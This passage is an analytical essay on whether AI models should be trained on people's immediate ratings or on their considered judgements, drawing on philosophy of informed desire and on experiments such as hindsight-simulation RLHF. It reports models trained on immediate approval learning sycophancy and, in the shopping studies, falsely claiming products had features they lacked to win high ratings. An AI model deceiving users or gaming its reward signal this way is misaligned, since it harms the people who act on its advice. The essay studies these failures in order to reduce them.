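In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids. This corrects Lonnie's belief about what would help, since he wanted to feel better all along. A person's fully informed self has no special wisdom about which ends to pursue, so his values differ from the actual person's only where vivid knowledge of the facts happens to change them.

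Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration and the rest of his condition, not because A+ judges them to be good. Those same facts explain why A+ wants what he wants for Lonnie. A+'s wants therefore indicate Lonnie's interests, and other people can hope to learn about those interests by studying Lonnie.

Lonnie can also learn about his interests himself. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys a 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and recovers. After several such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad. Railton predicts from this kind of trial and error that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and will agree most where they are most alike and can learn well from experience. He accepts that someone can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. If he is right, developers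 should find considered judgements easiest to obtain on matters that come up often and have quick, clear results, and harder to obtain on decisions such as starting a bakery, which most people make too rarely to learn from in this way.

Full information suits Railton's question, but it is too much for judging advice. If A+ knows all of Ruth's circumstances, he may know that a journalist is about to write about her, and then he would want her to go ahead with the flawed plan. Going ahead may be good for Ruth, but an assistant that encouraged her without knowing about the journalist would still have advised her badly.

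### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what the makers of a superintelligent AI should have it do. His answer begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act on the volition of humanity, by which he means what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more and thinking faster would mainly correct people's beliefs. Growing up together would let them influence each other through argument and company, which matters because people do not form their values in isolation.

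Becoming more like the person you wish to be corrects your values. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others from Steve. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Fred's volition therefore depends partly on his second-order desires, meaning his desires about what to desire, as well as on facts and further thought.

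The extrapolated people judge, and the AI's task is to work out their verdict. Yudkowsky names three things that should reduce the AI's confidence. Spread is how unpredictable someone's eventual wants are. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain those eventual wants to the person as he is now. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

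The more remote our future selves are from us, the less weight their recommendations should carry, but their warnings should lose less weight. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky would not have the AI urge cheesecake on people for that reason, but he would probably have it stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. He soon doubted that the starting design should include rules about how much agreement the AI needs before acting, because people might later want to replace them.

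He sets a much stricter limit on people helping one another. People are bad at extrapolating what someone else would want and too fond of interfering for that person's own good, so a friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". An assistant advising Ruth is much closer to the friend's position than to a superintelligence's. Under this rule, it should tell her about cancellations, but once she has understood them, it should not keep resisting on the theory that a wiser Ruth would stay in her job.

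### Whether one person can compare different lives

A+ is supposed to have all the relevant information and judge from it. This is hard to imagine when the choice is between whole ways of life. Suppose a fully informed Ruth has to compare forty years as a baker with forty years in an office. A list of facts would leave out what each life is like to live. To know that, she has to live through both, at least in imagination, but each life would change her tastes, so after living as a baker she would judge the office by a baker's tastes.

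Living one life after the other does not help much, because the first changes how she experiences the second. The excitement of a first business depends partly on not remembering ten others. If she forgets each life before the next, she must recover all the memories before she can compare them, and the person who then judges may not see things as either the baker or the office worker did. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that fully informed preferences are an unworkable standard for how well a life goes.

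Connie Rosati's 1995 article "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" raises a related doubt about authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. A Ruth with boundless knowledge and imagination might care about very different things, and it is unclear why the Ruth who bakes bread should listen to her. Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, so they cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be.

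Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among her motives. If Ruth admires people who can take criticism, her adviser should start from that ideal as well as from her love of praise. Railton replies on psychological grounds that if someone became vividly convinced that her fully informed self would not want her to have a desire, she would feel this as a reason not to act on it, even if logic did not require her to. This reply is persuasive for Lonnie's milk, but less so if Ruth could not follow her informed self's reasons.

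In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) partly addresses the difficulty by limiting what the adviser can want for Ruth. The adviser cannot want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and Ruth needs some rational way to arrive at any new desire. The adviser's reasonable recommendations therefore depend on what it could reliably convey to her. For example, an assistant can tell her a cancellation rate in one sentence, but it cannot convey the experience of forty years of baking.

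These objections matter little when someone is correcting a belief. Ruth does not need to live two lives to see that the business loses money when one subscriber in ten leaves each month. The objections do matter for choices about how to live, where developers would most need an account of the right answer.

### Why the order of reflection matters

Even a mind that knew every fact might reach different conclusions depending on how it reasoned. The two kinds of correction differ sharply in this respect, and a small calculation shows how.

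Suppose Ruth starts with odds of 4 to 1 that her plan will work. The cancellation figures are 20 times more likely if the plan will fail than if it will work, so they cut the odds to 0.2 to 1. A survey then shows strong local demand, which is twice as likely if the plan will work, so the odds rise to 0.4 to 1, or a probability of about 29 per cent. If she sees the survey first, the odds rise from 4 to 8 and then fall to 0.4. Probability theory gives the same answer in either order, and a person who reaches a different one has made a mistake.

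No comparable rule governs values. Suppose the weight Ruth gives to security over adventure, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5. Every talk with her sister, who argues for adventure, halves the weight. Every talk with her bank manager, who argues for security, moves it halfway to 1. If Ruth sees her sister first, the weight falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. If she sees the bank manager first, it rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. The order in which she hears the same two people decides whether she ends up leaning towards security or adventure.

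Longer reflection of the same kind would not settle her judgement. If she keeps visiting the bank and her sister in turn, w approaches a cycle of about 0.67 after each visit to the bank and 0.33 after each visit to her sister. She may then have no judgement that she would stand by. Real people may be steadier, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

Someone has to choose the procedure, and neutral grounds for the choice are hard to find. More information won't help us choose between the two Ruths, since both know what the sister and the bank manager said. Ruth could choose the procedure herself, before reflecting. But she may be torn about whom to trust, or may prefer a procedure that spares her bad news, and her choice would then be beyond criticism. She could instead choose as she would after reflecting, but that requires a procedure for reflecting on procedures. This test is also too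 easy to pass, since a customer persuaded by a skilled salesman will often say he is glad they talked.

Yudkowsky would start with a satisfactory procedure and let the people it extrapolates revise or replace it. This escapes the regress, because the process has to begin somewhere. But he concedes that different starting points may lead to different self-consistent endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he would accept any of them that gave people a good world to live in. He therefore thinks the lack of a neutral starting point may not matter much, provided all the endpoints are good, but somebody still has to judge whether they are.

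The best reply to the worry about order is that different outcomes can have a lot in common. In the long run, Ruth's w stays far from both 0 and 1. So after either talk, advice that suits only a person indifferent to money would be wrong for her, and so would advice that suits only a person who cares only about money. Many useful concepts have borderline cases, and developers could train on the clear ones.

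A more radical reply is that no imagined future self has authority over the present one. Ruth can treat the self who has seen the bank manager and the self who has seen her sister as two advisers, but she still has to decide. On this view, her decision partly creates the value it expresses. Developers could record that value afterwards but could not have discovered it beforehand by predicting where reflection would lead.

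### Whether people have a settled value before someone asks

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein questioned the more basic assumption that people have preferences that don't depend on how they are asked. One of their best-known findings, from the early 1970s, concerns pairs of bets such as a 95 per cent chance of winning £4 and a 20 per cent chance of winning £19. Each is worth £3.80 on average. Many people take the likely win when asked to choose, but put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize when asked to price both, so it is hard to say which bet they prefer.

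Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on this tradition to argue that people often assemble preferences on the spot instead of retrieving them. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent figure for how many die. After making a choice, they also often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. Ruth's click on the flattering answer may therefore have made her fonder of flattery. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms.

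These findings allow two interpretations. People may have settled values but report them with errors that depend on the question, in which case averaging over many wordings should reveal those values. Or they may have no settled values, in which case the average depends on the mix of wordings the researcher included. If people price one bet higher but choose the other, a study made up mostly of pricing questions will produce a different "true" preference from one made up mostly of choices.

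Whether a preference existed before anyone asked about it probably depends on the subject. Some of the studies Kanwal and Tran review found that choosing changes preferences most when they are weak or uncertain to begin with. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish momentary wants from practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values such as security, and they describe the abstract values as relatively persistent. Before anyone asked, Ruth surely wanted not to lose her savings, but she may not have had a view on how gently an assistant should break bad news.

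They propose that alignment should aim to govern how AI changes people's preferences over time, instead of satisfying the preferences people have now. But one of their conditions is that people endorse the changes on reflection, so they too have to define reflective endorsement, which means choosing a procedure.

### Two hard cases

Ruth's uncle writes a poem every morning. He knows the poems are poor, has no plans to publish them, and wants the assistant to admire them. He has taken time to consider whether honest criticism would do him more good, and has decided that it would not. He therefore reflectively endorses praise under the definition. An assistant that praised him would not be sycophantic in the sense used here, because his case does not call for correction.

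This seems the right result for his poems, but his endorsement of praise for them doesn't justify the assistant in agreeing with him about his heart tablets. Reflective endorsement also shows only what he would stand by for himself. If he planned to spend his wife's savings on printing the poems, his wish for praise would not show that praising them was right. Railton similarly treats what is good for a person and what is morally right as separate questions.

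The case is harder if the uncle believes that the poems are good. A fully informed version of him would know they are not, but might still want the actual uncle to keep hearing that they are, because the belief makes him happy and harms nobody. A model that had learned perfectly what people would endorse on reflection would therefore flatter some of them, so counting how rarely a model flatters people cannot by itself show how well it has learned this.

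Now suppose that Ruth, after much thought, decides that the assistant understands business better than she does and that she wants to defer to it. Let a be the assistant's rating of a plan and h the rating Ruth would reach on her own. After hearing the assistant, she endorses

e = d × a + (1 − d) × h

where d is the degree to which she defers. The gap between the assistant's rating and the one she endorses is a − e = (1 − d) × (a − h). If d is 0.9 and the assistant rates the plan 10 points higher than Ruth would, her endorsed rating reveals a disagreement of only 1 point. With complete deference the gap is zero whatever the assistant says, so her endorsement can no longer guide its training.

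A person can rationally defer to a good adviser, and the definition should allow that. But the definition becomes circular if the adviser's target is whatever she endorses and she endorses whatever the adviser recommends. Yudkowsky notes a similar circle in his own scheme, where people can get no answer from their extrapolated selves if the only method those selves know is to ask the same question again.

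Developers can avoid this problem for matters of fact. If Ruth defers because she wants the business to survive, they can check the assistant's advice against what happens to businesses and train it on the results. They cannot do this if she also asks the assistant whether she should care about the business at all. So when the definition serves as a training target, it must also require that her endorsement rest on something other than the word of the system in training, such as an aim of her own or evidence she could check.

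### What premise 3 requires

When every reasonable procedure leads to the same judgement, premise 3 requires developers to measure something that exists. Measuring it may be slow and expensive, but developers can check their progress by testing a quicker method against a thorough one. Reasonable procedures should agree in most cases where reflection corrects a belief.

When reflection can have several outcomes, developers must also either choose a procedure and defend the choice, or use only the comparisons on which the reasonable procedures agree. If they pool the results, they will lose information. Suppose half the judgements come from people who reflected as Ruth does after seeing her sister, half come from people who reflected as she does after the bank, and the two halves always disagree about answers A and B. A reward model fitted to these judgements gives both answers the same score,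 as it would if everybody were indifferent. Disagreement between people causes the same problem, but here it can arise within one person.

Training only on the points of agreement would leave some questions without a target. On those, an assistant might lay out the considerations and leave the choice to the user, which fits Ruth's wish to know the risk and decide for herself. But this is also a way of answering, and some users would rather have a recommendation, so developers would still need to know whether people endorse this approach.

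A person may have no reflective answer to some questions until she makes one up, or no answer that she would keep. Premise 3, as stated, is false for these questions because there is no judgement to turn into a signal. Developers could still give people good conditions for making up their minds, with accurate facts, time to think and no pressure from the assistant. But they would then be deciding how Ruth's values form, and could not justify that decision by pointing to values she already had.

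## What happens when models are trained on more considered judgements

Developers can improve on immediate approval without a full account of what reflection involves. One simple way is to let people see the results of an answer before they rate it. The best evidence for the target-choice argument comes from an experiment of this kind, which kept the learning method the same and changed only when the answers were judged.

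### Rating advice after its outcome

Nobody wants to wait nine months for each rating, or to let real businesses fail in order to collect them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, replace the wait with a simulation. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, collects each rating in four steps:

1. A real or simulated user asks the assistant for advice.
2. The user acts on it, for example by buying a television or leaving the shop.
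3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome of that action.
4. The rater sees the outcome as well as the conversation, and only then judges the answer.

Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF.

Without the simulation, a rater has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the assistant's answer influences the guess. The assistant can then earn a higher rating either by improving the outcome or by raising false hopes. If U is how well things go for the user by her own preferences, the difference is roughly this:

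immediate rating = average of U, given what the rater expects after the conversation

hindsight rating = average of U, given what the world model expects after the user's action

The conversation affects the user's immediate rating by changing what she does and what she expects to result. It affects the simulated outcome only through what she does, because developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

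When Ruth wrote the plan, she gave herself an 80 per cent chance of a working business, which was worth 10 points to her. With 1 more point for pleasantness, the flattering answer A scored 9. A more extravagant version of A that raised her hopes to 95 per cent would score 10.5, although her real chance would still be 10 per cent. In a hindsight simulation, she follows A and the business survives in about 10 futures out of 100. The exaggeration no longer raises the score, because both versions of A now average 2 points, compared with 5.5 for the candid answer B.

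This holds even if the world model is inaccurate. If it wrongly gave the flawed business a 30 per cent chance, both versions of A would score 4. The model's mistakes could still teach the assistant to give bad advice, but the assistant could not raise its score by exaggerating. Answer A still keeps its 1 point for pleasantness. Hindsight removes the reward for raising false hopes, but not the reward for praise that has no other effect, such as praise for the uncle's poems.

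Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to those of someone who has seen everything that followed. Suppose each month matters γ times as much as the month before. Ratings made with N months of hindsight can then miss at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two answers. With γ at 0.99, they could miss up to 90 per cent after nine months and up to 3 per cent after thirty years. A buyer can judge a television's resolution on the first evening, but a change of career takes much longer to judge. The proof also assumes that the rater's preferences stay fixed and guide her choices, apart from some random error, so it covers mistakes about outcomes but not changes of mind about what matters.

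### The shopping experiments

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that advise people about products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping test, the customer chooses between three products, and the chatbot sees a table of the products' prices and features. The customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution, and may also want to pay as little as possible. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

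A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the world model and the rater. It judged 10,000 pairs of conversations for training in each setting, and the researchers used its choices to train two smaller models. Trained on immediate judgements, one of these, Llama-2-7B, learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its simulated customers' average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility was −0.71. After hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the small model itself served as the world model, which suggests that the simulation doesn't need to be especially good.

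Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for 10 shopping scenarios and assigned half to each version of another model, Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers used these returns to calculate the regret rate.

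| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, but one of them left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is what the target-choice argument predicts. The same model, trained by the same method, behaved much better when it was trained on better judgements, and participants initially liked it almost as much.

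The evidence is a little weaker than it would usually be with 200 participants, because the researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance and people in the same scenario probably read much the same text. This makes the study closer to a comparison of ten pairs of conversations, so its tiny p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility) probably overstate its certainty. But the hindsight version did better consistently across the scenarios, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

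These chatbots oversold products rather than flattering customers, so the results do not show directly that hindsight reduces sycophancy. Liang and colleagues tested this separately with TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, on a model whose only extra training was in the shop. The sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, so lower scores are better. The model scored 0.685 before the extra training, 0.700 after training on immediate judgements and 0.667 after training on hindsight judgements. Its average accuracy on tests of made-up information improved more, from 0.44 to 0.50.

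Results on requests that nobody had judged are the kind of evidence that could support the target-choice argument. Training lowered the score by less than 2 points, which is a small change in the right direction, and the researchers report no margin of error for it. Learning to be truthful about televisions did little to stop the model from adapting its answers to what users like.

### What the shoppers did not have to decide

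Both chatbots learned from an AI rater, so even the one representing ordinary RLHF never received human ratings. Liang and colleagues checked the AI rater against people in 10 further scenarios, with 30 participants in each, and it agreed with the majority in all 10. That is encouraging, but a rater that agrees with the majority 74 per cent of the time would still match it in all 10 scenarios about one time in twenty. The judgements were also easy to imitate, because the AI rater's prompt stated exactly what the customer required.

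The researchers also gave the human participants their requirements, so anyone who returned a television did so because it lacked a feature they had been told to want. Participants didn't have to work out whether they would enjoy 8K resolution or would rather have saved the money. Hindsight training therefore corrected beliefs about outcomes, while the researchers supplied the values.

For Ruth, the equivalent would be to tell the assistant that she wants a business that survives, and then check whether it does. That would be useful, but it could not show how much candour should matter to her, or whether she was right to value having tried even though the business failed. Liang and colleagues leave differences in people's preferences and risk tolerance to later work.

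Hindsight can also miss a loss when the user's values are clear. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot named only the $950 one as suitable. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so nothing seemed wrong, although the same feature was available for $180 less. This chatbot had learned from ratings based only on the product the customer chose. The researchers also tried showing the rater full information about the outcome, but in ordinary life people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and some never regret bad advice.

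### Asking people to reflect first

For reflection to reveal people's values as well as correct beliefs, someone has to ask them about their values. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system for doing this, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In the first study, 21 people watched a computer-controlled character gather apples on a grid divided into four orchards, one of which belonged to the character, and judged whether it behaved "respectfully".

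The system first shows the person a few contrasting clips and asks them to judge each one and explain why. A language model then guesses which features the person relies on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others to consider, such as whether the character steals apples. The person replies and may revise their earlier answers. Next, the system asks about the clip whose classification is most uncertain. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new clips.

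Participants labelled 50 clips after the conversation, and the researchers tested the system's predictions on 20 of them. With respectful and disrespectful clips given equal weight, the system was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a model without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve when either choice would harm somebody. The system predicted 65 per cent of their labels correctly, and the comparison model 53 per cent.

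*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) takes these gains as evidence that structured reflection helps people communicate their preferences, even when their views do not change. But the gains could have other explanations. In the 2024 account, the comparison model had less information, because it used only what the same people had said before they reflected. Part of the gain may also have come from extra explanation that people could have given without reflecting.

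The other explanation is that the dialogue changed the views it was supposed to reveal. Several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definition of respect. They labelled the test clips afterwards, so the full system was predicting their revised views from a record of the revision, while the comparison model had only their earlier answers. The revised views may well have been better. To find out, the researchers could ask participants to label the clips again a month later, and compare their labels with those of a group that spent the same time explaining its judgements without suggestions.

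Labelling examples was sometimes a better use of people's time than reflection. In the car study, a simple network trained on 30 of a person's labels predicted the rest with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for the reflective system. At the participants' average speed, 30 labels took about 7 minutes, while the dialogue took 18. The comparison slightly favours the network, because people gave those labels after the dialogue and the network received a clean numerical summary of each dilemma.

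In the orchard study, the reflective system scored 68 per cent, while networks trained on 30 of each person's labels scored 59 per cent. Participants there disagreed more about what respect required, and only one pair relied on exactly the same features. A network trained on everyone's labels together had more data but scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing, because people were judging different things when they judged respect.

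Blair and colleagues did not train the character, or any other agent, on the judgements they modelled. Their studies therefore concern whether developers can obtain considered judgements (premise 3), but do not test whether a model trained on those judgements would act on them.

### Training the raters

Developers can also teach raters how to judge. This matters because a learning algorithm has to assume a rule for how people turn their values into choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get raters to follow the assumed rule instead of looking for one that fits raters better.

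Their raters compared short stretches of driving in a game where a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. In one stretch of three moves, a vehicle might collect two coins but end up eight moves from the goal. In another, it might collect none but end up two moves away. The first stretch earns −1 point and the second −3, so a rater who counts only points collected prefers the first. But with the best possible finish, the first vehicle would total 41 points and the second 45, so a rater who looks for good decisions prefers the second. If an algorithm assumes the first kind of rater but is trained on the second kind's choices, it may infer that people dislike coins.

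Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explained the game's scoring to all the raters. They then trained ten to judge by points collected and ten to judge by the quality of the decisions, and compared both groups with ten untrained raters. Each trained group's choices moved clearly towards its rule. When the algorithm inferred the scoring from the choices of the group trained on decisions, it played near-optimally more often than when it used untrained raters' choices. With the group trained on points, it did so less often than with untrained raters, even though the trained group's choices fit the algorithm's assumptions better. The researchers trace this to a technical weakness of the points rule, but their conclusion still credits all the training with better results.

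Rewording the question alone had a smaller effect. Nine raters answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine others answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Choices moved slightly towards the intended rule in both groups, but only the first group's shift was statistically significant.

It is unclear whether such training uncovers a target or imposes one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying scoring. They could check this in the game because they had supplied the scoring and could compare it with what the algorithm learned. With Ruth's preferences, there is no similar scoring to compare against.

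If luck saved Ruth's business, a rater trained to judge outcomes would choose the flattering answer A, while a rater trained to judge decisions would choose the candid answer B. Somebody has to decide which standard suits advice before training the raters. Training can uncover a target when raters already share an aim but apply it badly. When they disagree about the aim, training imposes the trainer's answer, as would a set of written principles.

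### Whether models learn the value or its surface signs

Suppose that developers have collected many genuine considered judgements. By premise 4, a model trained on them would reliably learn what they express. But answers that people endorse on reflection may tend to be blunter and contain more figures than flattering ones, and a model could learn these surface features without learning to be right.

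In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which of two such signals models pick up. They showed a model 5 to 40 choices in which an imaginary user always preferred the AI assistant with a particular value and a particular surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The test question then swapped the surface features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance with informal speech or justice with formal speech.

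The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the deeper value. Guessing would give 0.5. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25.

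Human readers could recognise the values. When the researchers told people which value a user preferred, people predicted the matching choice 91 per cent of the time. The models also did well when the researchers named the value in each option, which suggests that the models had trouble inferring the value from the user's choices. But none of the human validation studies gave people the same task as the models, so we don't know how many people would also have bet on formal speech.

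The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so a score of 0.30 shows which one the models favoured, not a failure to learn what the examples contained. It measures an instance of Sam Marks's problem of the thumbs-up button and the happy user, and the models leaned towards the equivalent of the button.

In real data, a value and a surface feature would rarely coincide so perfectly, and a few exceptions could matter a great deal. We can treat the score as odds of 3 to 7 that the user cares about the value. Suppose the user then makes one choice that keeps the value and gives up the surface feature. If people who care about the value would choose this way nine times in ten, and people who care about the feature one time in ten, the odds rise to 27 to 7, a probability of 79 per cent. A second such choice raises the probability to 97 per cent. This is how an ideal reasoner would respond,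 and the benchmark does not test whether models do the same.

Judging by this result, a practical remedy is to include some considered judgements that favour gentle answers and some that favour blunt ones, and to do the same for short and long answers. Developers can do this for any surface feature they think of, but they can't deliberately remove a coincidental correlation they haven't noticed.

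The benchmark also tests training only indirectly, because the models learn from examples in their prompts (in-context learning), which doesn't change the network's connections. Training adjusts those connections over thousands of comparisons and might lead a model to weigh values and surface features differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that their test reveals tendencies models have already acquired from large datasets, and they leave fine-tuning to future work. The newest models they tested date from April 2025, so current ones may score differently. The task was also to predict a user's choices, which a model can do without adopting the user's values.

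### How far premise 4 holds

Liang and colleagues' experiment shows that premise 4 can hold under favourable conditions. Their chatbots learned from hindsight judgements and gave better advice in scenarios outside the training data. But the chatbots could see the product table, which contained the facts that decided whether a purchase was good. Ruth, by contrast, may never tell an assistant about her savings or how well she bears disappointment. The assistant could learn to ask her, but only if its training rewards asking, and Liang and colleagues did not test that.

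A model can also overshoot a better target. Cheng and colleagues' small model ended up validating people less often than human respondents had. The benchmark adds a reason to expect such errors, since a model can fit many of its training pairs by learning the surface rule "validate less".

Premise 4 is therefore plausible where the model has access to the grounds for a judgement and the training data separate those grounds from tone and style. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for judgements about how to live. A direct test would have the same people judge the same pairs of answers twice, once on first reading and again after checking the facts and thinking the answers over. Researchers would vary tone independently of substance, train one model on each set of judgements, and test both on a new kind of request. Premise 4 would pass this test for that kind of request if the model trained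 on considered judgements matched people's considered judgements about as well as the other model matched their immediate ones.

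## Why ratings cannot show which judgements are mistakes

In the shopping experiments, Liang and colleagues knew which ratings to trust because they had told each customer what to look for. Developers who train an assistant on ordinary people's ratings have no record of what each person was looking for. They may have Ruth's thumbs-up and, nine months later, her regret, but they still have to decide which of the two was the mistake. Critics who take the restatement reply furthest argue that no number of ratings can settle this, because each rating reflects both a person's values and her mistakes, and developers see only the rating.

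### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made the argument in an essay called "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He imagined developers who had unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They had to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered even this version of the problem wide open.

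Ruth's table would list the answer she would pick for every plan, on every evening, before and after every possible conversation. It would show that she picks the flattering answer A before she sees the cancellation figures and the candid answer B afterwards. But it would not mark either choice as a mistake.

Predicting Ruth's choices more accurately doesn't show which of them are mistakes. Researchers normally prefer the model that predicts its data more accurately, and a perfectly accurate model of Ruth would predict that she picks A on the evening she writes the plan. A system built to act as that model predicts can only imitate her. To advise her better than she would advise herself, it has to treat some of her behaviour as mistaken and rely on the rest. The error model specifies which behaviour is mistaken, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

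RLHF already contains a very simple error model. The Bradley-Terry formula treats a choice of the lower-scoring answer as random noise. If raters consistently favour flattery, the formula treats that entire preference as part of what they value. Christiano doubts that a realistic error model would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning can't supply a realistic error model either, because predictive accuracy doesn't show which parts of a decision are good and which are bad.

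He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple error model is about right. Buying a television with a required feature seems to be one of these tasks. He says the approach probably fails for tasks such as running a company, which Ruth wanted advice about.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation of what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails. They describe a person with three objects. The policy π is what she does in every situation. The reward R is what she wants. The planner p is her way of turning wants into actions, including all her skills and biases. Together they satisfy

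p(R) = π

The observer knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R. Watching the person for longer would not help, since the observer can already predict everything she will do.

Any reward fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Such a planner gives the right behaviour whether the person wants wealth, poverty or nothing. This ambiguity also makes it dangerous to act. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI does without knowing the reward, its loss under some possible reward would be at least half the worst possible loss.

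Results like this usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose that Ruth prefers flattering answers about her business and accurate answers about her tax return. Five explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
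|---|---|
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the choices she makes | Always takes the best option |
| To avoid making those choices | Always takes the worst option |
| A business that survives and a correct tax return | Sensibly, except that she overrates her own plans |
| A business that fails and a wrong tax return | As in the row above, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants |

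Most people would accept only the fourth explanation. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. No explanation can be much shorter, because running the explanation produces the behaviour. Each of the first three adds only a short instruction to the behaviour, so it might need 10,020 bits. The fourth also has to specify how much Ruth overrates each kind of plan and why that counts as an error. If this takes it to 10,500 bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, the fourth starts out 2^480 times less probable than any of the first three.

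Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations like the first three are close to the minimum length if the programming language has a short way to express operations such as reversing a sign. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. Their evidence is that people's judgements of rationality are very detailed. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to give the size of such effects in every case. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and between people, and one person's judgements change with the order of the questions.

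The conjecture could be wrong, and the shortest description of Ruth's behaviour may include her wish for a successful business. The fourth explanation would then be about as short as the first three, but so would the fifth, because it only reverses two signs. An observer who preferred simpler explanations still could not tell whether Ruth wants her business to succeed or fail.

Nobody seriously believes the fifth explanation, but rejecting it requires a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a normative assumption. Observation alone cannot provide one, and they compare this limit to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

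### What a 70 per cent preference can mean

The difficulty remains after we discard the absurd explanations. Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose the flattering answer. As in the earlier example with seven raters in ten, the log-odds of this choice are 0.85, so on the simplest error model

value difference + bias = 0.85

The value difference is how much more the raters value the flattering answer than the candid one, and the bias is any pull towards flattery that does not reflect their values. Many pairs of numbers add up to 0.85:

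| Explanation | Value difference | Bias | Predicted share choosing flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| They value flattery and have no bias | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| They value both answers equally | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| They value candour but have a strong bias | −1 | 1.85 | 70% |
| They love flattery but try to resist it when rating | 2 | −1.15 | 70% |

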